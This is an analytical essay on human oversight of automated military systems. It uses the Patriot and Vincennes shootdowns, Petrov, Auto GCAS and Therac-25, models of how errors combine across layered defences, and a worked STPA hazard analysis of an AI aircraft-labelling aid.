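7. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the expected target. There was no ballistic missile there, but the seeker found the F-18, and the interceptor destroyed it. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

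The two accounts disagree about whether the command centre gave an order to launch. Central Command found that it had ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director only meant to prepare for a launch, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An investigator could reasonably describe the same words as a launch order, because they resulted in a launch.

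The accounts also disagree about what the batteries detected. Central Command said the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, but the published summary did not explain how. Hawley says the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The difference matters for prevention because better IFF could help a crew recognise a real aircraft, but a false track has no transponder to reply.

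The second battery's report probably made people more confident that the missile was real than it should have. Suppose each battery has a 1 per cent chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. If their errors are independent, both will show one together only once in 10,000 moments. If a single source of interference always affects both, this will happen once in 100 moments, and the second report adds nothing to the first. To judge how much the second report added, the operators would have needed to know whether the two radars could be wrong for the same reason.

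The standby procedure made this accident possible because it put the final control over firing in an unexpected place. What a launcher did now depended on two settings:

| | Launcher on standby | Launcher ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Does not fire | Fires if a person approves |
| Automatic mode | Does not fire | Fires unless a person stops it |

Suppose a workshop locks a power saw's trigger on and stops the saw by switching off the socket. A worker who switches on the socket to get ready will start the saw. In the same way, an order that sounded like preparation was the last step before launch. The director might have checked the track less carefully if he expected to make another decision later.

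The standby rule did not necessarily make Patriot more dangerous overall. If the launchers had been kept at ready, a battery in automatic mode could have fired at the same false track without an order. The rule gave people a chance to intervene, but it failed in a way that was new to them. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have made the approval explicit, although Hawley thinks that mode gives crews too little support against ballistic missiles.

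An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. A reprimand would not have fixed the wording of the order, or a display or drill that let an officer lose track of the batteries' mode.

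### What changed after the second shootdown

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in the campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, and Hawley notes that it was lucky no more came. The rule reduced the danger to friendly aircraft by giving up much of Patriot's ability to protect troops, and similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

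Hawley and colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. They recommended redefining the operators' role to give them real oversight of the system, and reconsidering how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and training that included confusing scenarios and surprises.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions and built incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees now learn to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley writes that by 2017 the Army had not lengthened the training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. This is some evidence that crews had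 learned to recognise situations like the 2003 accidents but had not become much better at handling new ones.

Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. US policy had required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot for roughly 20 years without clearly defining it, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if a person was at the console. Hawley and colleagues offer a stricter definition, under which the decision whether to shoot must come from conscious problem solving. Inspectors would find that harder to check, because a crew that agrees with the machine after careful thought presses the same button as one that agrees out of habit.

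### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake from the Patriot crews. Their machine had the right information, but they acted on wrong information. On 3 July 1988 the ship was in the Strait of Hormuz, exchanging fire with small Iranian boats. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the American ship USS Stark the year before. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport and climbed.

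Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was ascending and that its transponder was sending a civilian signal, but key crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military signal. The captain, fearing an attack by an Iranian F-14 fighter, authorised two missiles, which destroyed the airliner. The official investigation attributed the shootdown to human error under stress.

Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis that found Aegis had worked correctly, and they present the case as an example of bias against automation. In the Lieber Institute article, Mitt Regan describes a display flaw that complicates this account. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or by hand. A systems engineer had suggested an interface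 showing the rate of change, but the designers did not adopt it.

Suppose the screen shows an aircraft at 8,000 feet and, 15 seconds later, at 8,500. It is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute. The calculation is easy, but an operator in a firefight has to remember the first number, match it to the right aircraft and keep the two readings in order. Swapping them makes the climb look like a descent at the same rate, and an operator who already expects an attack may not notice the mistake.

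Both descriptions of Aegis can be true. The system measured the altitude correctly and displayed it as its designers intended, so it would have passed a test of its data. But it did not give the crew the information they needed in a form they could use quickly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge something similar in a note, citing research that pointed to the interface and to other biases, such as the tendency to seek evidence for an existing belief.

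This is harder to call a bias against automation because Aegis gave the operators no conclusion to reject. It showed them altitudes, and they had to work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. But the missing rate of change cannot explain why the crew reported a military transponder signal when the aircraft was sending a civilian one. The display flaw therefore accounts for at most one of the two false reports, and a better display might not have saved the airliner.

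### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that organisations shape how far people trust a machine. In their account, Aegis and Patriot work very similarly, but the Army favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy favoured people's. If the technology really was the same, the services' doctrine and training would be the obvious explanations for the difference in how crews behaved.

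The two systems were probably less alike than this suggests. Kahn and colleagues match them function by function, from manual identification to automatic firing, but their source for Patriot's functions is a 1987 Army manual that predates the missile-defence upgrades. The comparison also leaves out how much control operators had within each mode. Aegis crews set the parameters of their doctrine statements themselves. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few such choices, according to Hawley, and the criteria that flagged the Tornado as a threat were generic ones already in the computer. But Patriot crews could apparently at least limit the mode to one kind of target, since Hawley describes the batteries in the F-18 case as in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

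The missions differed too. Engineers began developing Patriot in the 1960s to shoot down aircraft and later gave it the ability to intercept other targets, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In 2003 it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews were looking for missiles and mistook aircraft for them. The Vincennes crew were fighting boats, had reason to expect an air attack and mistook an airliner for a fighter. A Navy crew sent to guard troops in Kuwait might also have come to rely on automatic mode, simply because ballistic missiles leave so little time to react.

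Some of the evidence for the Navy's preference for human judgement is also weaker than it looks. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and a Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show how the Vincennes crew had trained. It also tells sailors that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, a Navy crew might also have endangered the Tornado, whose IFF was broken.

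Involving more people did not prevent Patriot from shooting down the F-18 or the Vincennes from shooting down the airliner. The crews of two batteries and the staff of a command centre agreed about a missile that did not exist, and several sailors on the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending when it was not. In both cases, people passed on false information and others acted on it. A larger team is more useful if some of its members check the original data.

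These accidents still refute some general claims. The Vincennes shows that correct data in the machine does not guarantee a correct decision, and the F-18 shows that a launch can require a human order and still happen without anyone deciding to launch. The accidents cannot settle which service had the safer doctrine, because one had two shootdowns in a month of war and the other had one in a different war with different targets. They also don't establish how much each component contributed, and the British inquiry listed its eight factors without ranking them. Neither Regan nor Kahn and colleagues identify a specific fault in the Vincennes's rules of engagement, so the claim that technology, people and doctrine all failed has better support in the Patriot cases.

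Comparing the services properly would also require records of when crews correctly doubted or trusted the machine, but accident boards rarely investigate aircraft that land safely.

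## Can strength in one component make up for weakness in another?

In 2003, commanders who no longer trusted Patriot's software tried to make up for it with a procedure, putting the launchers on standby, but the attempt failed. The forklift driver with worn brakes is a counterexample to the strong form of the non-compensation claim, that every such attempt must fail.

The weak form of the claim is that strength in one component can make up for weakness in another, but only within limits. This is harder to refute than the strong form but less useful, because the same is true of almost everything. An organisation choosing between a better model and a better-trained crew needs to know where the limits are.

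### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose an inspector scores a system from 0 to 1 on each component and gives 0.95 for technology, 0.95 for people and 0.4 for doctrine. The inspector could combine the scores by taking their average, product or minimum, and each method leads to a different conclusion about what to improve.

| | Original scores | Technology raised to 1.0 | Doctrine raised to 0.45 |
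|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Averaging the component scores lets a gain in one component cancel an equal loss in another. A system with a perfect machine, a perfect crew and no usable rules would still average 0.67 out of 1, even though it might fire at anything.

The strong form of the claim, in numbers, is that a system's score is the minimum of its components' scores. The system is then only as good as its worst component, so perfecting the machine adds nothing if the people or doctrine are weaker. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, compares this to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The comparison fits best when each component limits how much work gets through. If a model can flag 40 vehicles an hour, analysts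 can check 30 and the rules allow 10 strikes, there will be at most 10 strikes an hour however fast the model is. But a more accurate model could still reduce the number of wrong vehicles among those 10, so the minimum usually underestimates safety.

The product fits a system in which every component has to do its part and each fails independently. If the scores are probabilities, all three components do their part 36 per cent of the time. That is lower than the worst score because the other two components sometimes fail as well. The product allows a little compensation. If the doctrine score falls from 0.4 to 0.38, raising technology from 0.95 to 1.0 exactly cancels the loss. But no improvement in technology and people can raise the system's score above the doctrine score. The product is therefore a version of the weak form with a limit on compensation.

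In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) describes production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the result. The title refers to the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after NASA launched it at a temperature that made them malfunction. Kremer multiplies workers' scores across tasks, so with ten tasks, workers who each score 0.95 produce 60 per cent of the maximum, and those who each score 0.90 produce only 35 per cent. He cites textile mills of the early twentieth century, which used the same equipment worldwide, yet one worker in New England did as much as 2.3 in Germany or nearly 6 in India. Kremer thinks a process of this kind could turn small differences in skill into gaps that large, though he accepts that the patterns he cites may have other causes.

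In Kremer's theory, a worker with a score of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and ruin the product otherwise, or might always deliver 95 per cent of the product's value. Average output is the same in both cases, but a safety analyst has to distinguish between them, because a crew that is slightly slow in every engagement poses a very different risk from one that shoots at the wrong aircraft one time in twenty.

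The theory also matters to anyone buying AI, because when the components multiply, improving one helps more if the others are already good. Raising technology from 0.95 to 1.0 adds about 0.02 to the system's score when doctrine is at 0.4, but 0.045 when doctrine is at 0.95. An army with poor doctrine would therefore get less than half as much benefit from the same upgrade as an army with good doctrine.

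Economists now apply similar reasoning to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a sequence of dependent steps and finds that it can make sense for a firm to give AI a step that people do better, because the steps on either side are already automated. It also finds that the returns to better AI need not rise steadily. The model is about cost, but automating that step could also remove a person who would have noticed an error halfway through.

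Challenger is an awkward example for the claim that strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another. As Kroll and colleagues point out, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk from the seals. A firm rule against launching in the cold would have made up for the weak seals, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather, but it launched anyway.

### A person who checks the machine

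None of the three methods allows for backups. If any one component could prevent an accident by itself, the same scores would mean that all three failed together with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.15 per cent. The system would then be safe 99.85 per cent of the time, and its score would rise from 0.36 to almost 1. How far one component can compensate for another depends at least as much on how they are connected as on how good each one is.

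Kremer discusses a case between these extremes. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Inspecting the work saved him from wasting time on a bad figure, though it did not repair the figure. Rejection is often even more valuable in safety, because an analyst who rejects a wrong target gives up a strike and may save a life.

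When a person checks a machine's output, the share of outputs with undetected errors is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the person misses. Suppose a machine errs 5 per cent of the time and its users miss 10 per cent of the errors. Then 0.5 per cent of outputs have undetected errors. If the organisation buys a machine that errs only 1 per cent of the time, but its users come to trust it and miss 60 per cent of the errors, that share rises to 0.6 per cent.

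These figures are illustrative, and the experiments on pilots, doctors and cadets don't show that a fivefold improvement in a machine would make people miss six times as many of its errors. In this example, the new machine is safer as long as its users miss less than half of its errors. A machine that errs less than 0.5 per cent of the time would be safer than the old arrangement even if nobody checked it. Overtrust can therefore cancel a moderate improvement in the technology, but not a sufficiently large one.

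The person can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs. Suppose users of each machine do this to 2 per cent of its correct outputs.

| | Old machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors the person misses | 10% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Errors the person adds | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Total errors with the person | 2.4% | 2.6% |
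| Total errors without the person | 5% | 1% |

The person halves the old machine's errors but more than doubles the better machine's. In general, a check reduces total errors when *e*(1 − *m*) is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *m* is the share of errors the person misses and *f* is the share of correct outputs the person spoils. As *e* gets smaller, the left side shrinks towards zero and the right side grows towards *f*. This is one way to explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse.

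The total counts all errors equally, even though some are worse than others, as a missed swimmer is worse than a false alarm at the pool. A commander might accept many needlessly cancelled strikes to prevent one strike on civilians.

Engineers also become less careful when technology is reliable. Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, gives the example of a computer's clock, which fails only once or twice a decade. Programmers therefore don't write checks for a failed clock, and when one does fail, it can disrupt power grids, medical equipment and bank accounts. Google found that many of its costliest outages happened because design teams had assumed its internal services would never fail, so it began deliberately triggering errors in them. Bellotti, who was then running engineering teams at a defence software company, concludes that eliminating errors can sometimes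 be counterproductive. That seems right for errors that do little harm and keep people in practice, but it would be a poor reason to keep a machine whose errors do serious harm.

### When layers of defence multiply

Multiplying the machine's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate gives a reliable estimate of how many errors get through only if the miss rate was measured on the machine's actual errors. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of obvious mistakes in a training exercise may catch a far smaller share of the machine's mistakes.

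The difficulty grows with each extra layer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of a model's errors. If they miss them independently, both will miss only 1 per cent. But suppose 8 per cent of the errors look convincing to everyone, perhaps because the image resembles a truck. Both reviewers always miss those, and each misses about 2 per cent of the rest. Each still misses about 10 per cent overall, so testing them individually would show no difference from the independent case. But adding the second reviewer now reduces missed errors only from about 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

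The usual picture of layered defence is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and a hazard causes harm when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random. If they also do so independently, a few mediocre barriers can give excellent protection. Four barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000.

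Kroll and colleagues object to the assumption of random failure. Organisations often multiply several small probabilities of failure, some supplied by the component's manufacturer, and then ignore the tiny result. These probabilities are also valid only if the components are properly maintained. If one cut to the maintenance budget affects all four barriers, they will tend to fail together.

The criticism applies more strongly to the arithmetic than to Reason's own account. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors by frontline workers, from latent ones, such as poor management decisions and flawed design. A latent failure can easily weaken several barriers at once. Drawing the barriers as separate slices, or treating an accident as a chain of events, makes this easy to overlook.

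Independent information has helped stop a dangerous error. In 1979 computer errors led several American military headquarters to believe that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. According to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), crews prepared nuclear bombers for launch before radar and satellite reports showed that the alarm was false. Those reports could expose the error because the radars and satellites did not share the computers' fault.

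A person and an AI can rely on the same information, just as two machines can. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when a person advised by an AI has a lower expected loss than either the person or the AI alone. This depends on how much their information overlaps. When the overlap is low, the combination does better than either alone until the AI is capable enough to do better by itself. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from misusing its advice outweighs the small benefit, and a strong AI does better without the person. The combination does best only when the AI's capability is between these two levels, and that range narrows as the overlap grows. This is a theorem about a simplified decision-maker, so it doesn't establish how much overlap is too much for a real analyst, but it gives a reason to measure the overlap.

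Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that if everyone in a command relies on the same models, the differences in thinking that let people recognise what those models miss will disappear. Ten officers reviewing a plan at a headquarters could then provide little more protection than one.

### Cases in which compensation worked

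Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations at Georgia Tech and a former US Navy intelligence officer, writes in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* (2026) that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. Some organisations waste advanced technology, he says, while others "can compensate for technological weaknesses". This judgement, which he draws from experience, directly contradicts the strong form. It also implies a limit on compensation, because good technology does not make up for the weakness of an organisation that wastes it.

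Research on high-reliability organisations supports the idea that strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. Their examples included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, crowded deck and many of the crew are young and soon move on. The researchers credited constant practice, overlapping checks and a willingness to defer to expertise over seniority. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop flight operations.

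This is good evidence that people and doctrine can make hazardous technology much safer. It is weaker evidence about how often they will, since the researchers chose organisations with good records and couldn't say how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. Carrier crews also learn how their aircraft go wrong by handling the same kinds every day, whereas users of an AI model have less chance to learn this way if its developer keeps updating it.

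Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person correcting a machine. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites signalled the launch of an American missile and then four more. He reported a malfunction to army headquarters. Sweeney writes that an investigation later traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off clouds.

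Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's main reason for judging the alert false: the Americans would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar could detect missiles only minutes after the satellites, though, so it may have confirmed his decision more than it prompted it. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said the alert made him suspicious because it was so strong and clear. It had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. He was using knowledge that was not part of the satellite system, including a view of how a real attack would look.

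So a person did make up for a faulty machine, but it is less clear that an organisation could rely on this. Petrov told the BBC that he had never been certain the alarm was false and put the odds at 50-50. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues would have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the safeguard depended on who was on duty. The army also did little to encourage others to act as he had. It first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and finally reprimanded him for errors in the logbook.

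A report of an attack might not have led to war either. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, argues on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that nobody would have launched missiles because of an alarm from the early-warning system, let alone one from just its satellites. He says the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. On this account, doctrine was a layer of defence in addition to Petrov, because a rule that requires a different kind of evidence protects against a false alarm whoever is on duty.

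Doctrine can also make up for a person's mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine became convinced that war had begun and almost fired a nuclear torpedo. Sweeney reports that three officers on board had to agree to the launch and that one refused. The rule let him stop the launch, but it would have achieved nothing if he had deferred to the captain.

Fighter aircraft are the clearest case of technology making up for human weakness. A pilot can black out in a tight turn, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that he flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) checks the aircraft's position against a digital terrain map and pulls up if a crash is imminent. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75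 per cent of F-16 fatalities and the system can prevent 98 per cent of them, which implies that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

That is an estimate from one of the system's developers. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports that the system has actually saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one person it saved, a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high g-forces. More training would not have helped him once he was unconscious.

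Auto GCAS works well partly because its failures have little to do with the pilot's. A pilot's blackout does not affect the system's map or satellite navigation. The hazard is also easy to define, since the ground does not move and engineers can calculate when an aircraft is about to hit it. They have no comparable way to calculate whether a person in a car is a combatant. Air Combat Command says the system is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so pilots have little reason to find it a nuisance. They can also override it. Before the Air Force fitted it to the F-16 fleet, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers had put it through about 1,600 automatic recoveries by the end of one set of flight tests.

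The safeguard still depends on people, including the technicians who maintain its components. Automatic intervention can itself be dangerous, as the 737 MAX showed.

### Building control in beforehand

Human approval can still be a weak safeguard despite these successes. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to correct a targeting system's errors, because time is short, information is incomplete and a mistake can kill. In his view, people cannot reliably rescue a badly built system at that point, so they should exercise most of their control when they design it.

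In Santoro's example, soldiers see a white van like one that intelligence has linked to a threat. They have to judge it by its movements, its timing and how near it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a soldier under extreme pressure to do better. The remaining choice is between missing threats and harming civilians. He thinks leaders should make it in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators in a hurry will make it inconsistently.

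The argument about novelty is less convincing than the rest. A soldier may recognise that the van belongs to a local baker, or that children are climbing into it, even if nobody thought to include either fact in the model. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack, but he had an idea of what one would look like. Santoro's position partly allows for this, since he rejects reliance on an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses", which differs from relying on one who has other information and enough time to use it.

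Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) calls it a design failure to give a person no function except approving the machine's actions. The opinion piece cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, which had serious software faults. It often stopped with an unclear error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine, sometimes dozens of times a day. Six patients received overdoses and three of them died. The operators' approval did not compensate for the faulty software, because they had learned from using that same software to ignore its warnings.

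Human approval can also lose its value when people have too many decisions to approve. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) predicts that overloaded decision-makers in future wars will bundle decisions and defer excessively to AI, leaving at best an illusion of human control. This is a forecast, but a plausible one, since people often click through a long series of consent forms without reading each one.

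Santoro would keep operators but have them watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of engagements, and intervene when they found one. If a system normally flags 2 vans in every 100 and today it flags 12, an operator has reason to stop it without judging any particular van. This is a more realistic job than approving each target in a few seconds, but it requires enough engagements to show a pattern. The Patriot crews of 2003 had too few, so an operator who waited for a pattern would have noticed the problem only after people had died.

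Built-in control avoids that delay, and Kroll and colleagues consider it better still to remove a hazard than to manage it. A weapon that physically cannot fire towards a hospital does not depend on anyone noticing the hospital at the time. But a mistake made in advance applies everywhere the system is used, as it did when programmers gave Patriot its broad definition of an anti-radiation missile. Someone still has to be able to discover that the design was wrong, and operators are often the first to see the evidence. Built-in control therefore changes what operators should do more than it reduces the need for good operators.

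### When a weakness also disables the remedy

The cases support the weak form of the claim, that strength in one component can sometimes make up for weakness in another. This works when the stronger component has information of its own, does not fail for the same reasons as the weaker one, and can act before the harm occurs. It also has to stay strong once people begin to rely on it. Auto GCAS meets these conditions for one narrow hazard. Petrov had the information, but his success depended on one officer's judgement. The Therac-25 operators had almost no means of compensating for the machine's faults beyond a button.

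Some weaknesses are hard to offset because they damage the component that would have to offset them. Suppose an army's skilled analysts check the output of a mediocre vehicle-recognition model. With a second camera and ten minutes for each decision, they could probably make up for much of the model's weakness. If the army replaces the second camera with a written summary from the same model, the analysts lose their independent information. If their commander cuts the ten minutes to twenty seconds, they lose the chance to use that information. In either case, the analysts are as skilled as before but can no longer make up for the model's weakness.

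Weak doctrine may therefore be the hardest weakness to compensate for, since doctrine determines how much time, information and authority everyone has. The accident record suggests this but doesn't measure it. The forklift driver with worn brakes can stay safe by driving at walking pace only if the manager has not set a quota that requires driving faster. People can sometimes make up for bad doctrine by ignoring it, and Petrov may have done so, since his job was to report an attack when the system detected one. But an organisation can't plan on that kind of disobedience.

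## Methods for analysing the whole system

A shorter deadline can stop an analyst from catching a model's errors, but testing the analyst and the model separately would not reveal this. Finding the problem requires examining the deadline, the analyst and the model together, preferably before an accident. Nancy Leveson developed a method for doing this, which engineers now use widely in aviation, defence and the car industry.

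### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a loss of control. Older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers can prevent by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between failures. In STAMP, every system has safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when nothing enforces them. A broken part can cause a loss of control, but parts that all work as designed can also violate a constraint together.

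A controller in this model can be a thermostat, a pilot, a manager or a government inspector. Each one acts on some process, gets feedback about it and relies on a representation of its current state, which Leveson calls a process model. This model can be held in a person's mind or as stored values in a program. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. If a van's reversing camera makes a wall look two metres further away than it is, a driver who relies on the camera may hit the wall however well they steer.

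*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed a discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. All the safety devices had worked as designed until the reactor gave way.

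The rest of the analysis covers people and rules. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators had no training in start-ups and had written their own start-up instructions without the experience to do it well. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, much as the Vincennes crew's displays did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

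Leveson worked from the official accident report and knew what had happened, which makes it much easier to pick out the relevant facts than it is before an accident.

### Four steps with an aircraft-labelling aid

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Suppose an air-defence post guards a port near a busy airport. An AI aid labels each aircraft as civil or hostile, a duty officer decides whether the launcher may fire, and headquarters writes the rules.

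The analysts first agree on the losses to prevent. Here there are two: people in a civil aircraft die, or an attacker kills people in the port. Then they name the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- The post is engaging an aircraft that is not hostile.
- A hostile aircraft is within striking distance of the port and the post is not engaging it.

"The aid gives a wrong label" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it is not on the list. Analysts who started from it would concentrate on the aid and might overlook other ways the system could shoot at an airliner. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list is meant to define what unsafe means, and they recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards.

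The analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. The post must not engage aircraft that are not hostile, and it must engage hostile ones before they can strike. The analysts need both constraints, because a post that never fired would satisfy the first. They can add another for when prevention fails, for example that the post must detect a mistaken engagement in time to call it off.

Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Critics of whole-system methods object that there is no natural boundary, since the rules depend on headquarters, headquarters depends on a ministry, and so on. Leveson and Thomas answer that analysts should include whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material but not which way the wind blows. This is a sensible rule when one organisation designs the system. In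 the example, though, a company controls the aid and headquarters controls the firing rules. If either does the analysis alone, the other's decisions will be outside the boundary, so the analysis needs a sponsor with authority over both.

In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom. By the convention that VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes, elements with more authority go nearer the top and downward arrows show their commands. The diagram also shows the feedback each controller receives. In table form, the post looks like this:

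| Controller | What it does | What it has to know | Where it gets this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Sets the alert level and the firing rules | How the post is performing | The officer's reports |
| Duty officer | Gives or withdraws permission to fire | Whether an aircraft is hostile | The label, the radar picture, a radio link to the airport |
| Labelling aid | Labels aircraft | Position, speed and identification reply | Radar and the identification receiver |

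Even this rough version shows that headquarters hears about the aid only through the officer, so if officers do not report wrong labels, nobody who can change the rules will learn of them.

In the third step, the analysts consider how each action could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four standard types of unsafe action, which apply to both people and software.

| Type | Officer's permission to fire | Aid's "hostile" label |
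|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The officer withholds permission while an attacker approaches | The aid labels an attacker civil |
| Given when it is unsafe | The officer gives permission to fire at an airliner | The aid labels an airliner hostile |
| Too early or too late | The officer gives permission before the pilot can answer a radio call | The label appears after the attacker is in range |
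| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Permission stays in force after the threat has gone | The label stays on after new data show an airliner |

The fourth step is to find scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the officer could give permission to fire at an airliner because of a problem in the technology, the people or the doctrine. The aid might label a slow regional flight hostile because its training data included few propeller aircraft. The officer might be tired and read the label of a neighbouring aircraft. Headquarters might have ordered officers to treat any aircraft that gives no identification reply as hostile, without considering that an airliner's transponder can break.

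Another scenario arises only from the interaction between the components. The company designed the aid to show "hostile" whenever the estimated chance that an aircraft is hostile is at least 20 per cent, because the company assumed that an officer would then look more closely. Headquarters assumed that the label meant near certainty, so it told officers to give permission to fire within 15 seconds of a hostile label unless other evidence shows that the aircraft is civil. An airliner with an estimated 75 per cent chance of being civil therefore gets the hostile label, the officer finds no further evidence within 15 seconds and gives permission, and the launcher fires.

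The aid met its specification and the officer obeyed the rule. The rule, which an investigator could blame, would have been reasonable if the label had meant what headquarters thought it meant. The company could raise the threshold, headquarters could allow more time, or the screen could show the probability instead of a label. Any of these might help, though a higher threshold would miss more attackers. Thomas (2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes STPA can help anticipate, and this scenario involves both.

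The analysts also look for cases in which a controller gives a safe command but it has no effect. For example, the officer might realise the mistake and withdraw permission after the missile has launched. If the missile cannot abort in flight, the system cannot meet the constraint about calling off a mistaken engagement. Analysts can find this problem in a diagram before it leads to an accident.

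### The same post in a fault tree and a failure-mode table

A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". In a simple tree for the post, the launcher fires at an airliner if the aid mislabels it and the officer misses the error. Suppose the aid violates its specification and labels one civil aircraft in 1,000 hostile, and officers in drills miss one such error in ten. If those failures are independent, the post will fire at one civil aircraft in 10,000.

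Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes in the other direction. Analysts list the parts and record how each could fail and what would follow.

| Part | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Loses an aircraft for several seconds | The aid works from an old position |
| Labelling aid | Violates its specification and labels an airliner hostile | The officer sees a threat that isn't there |
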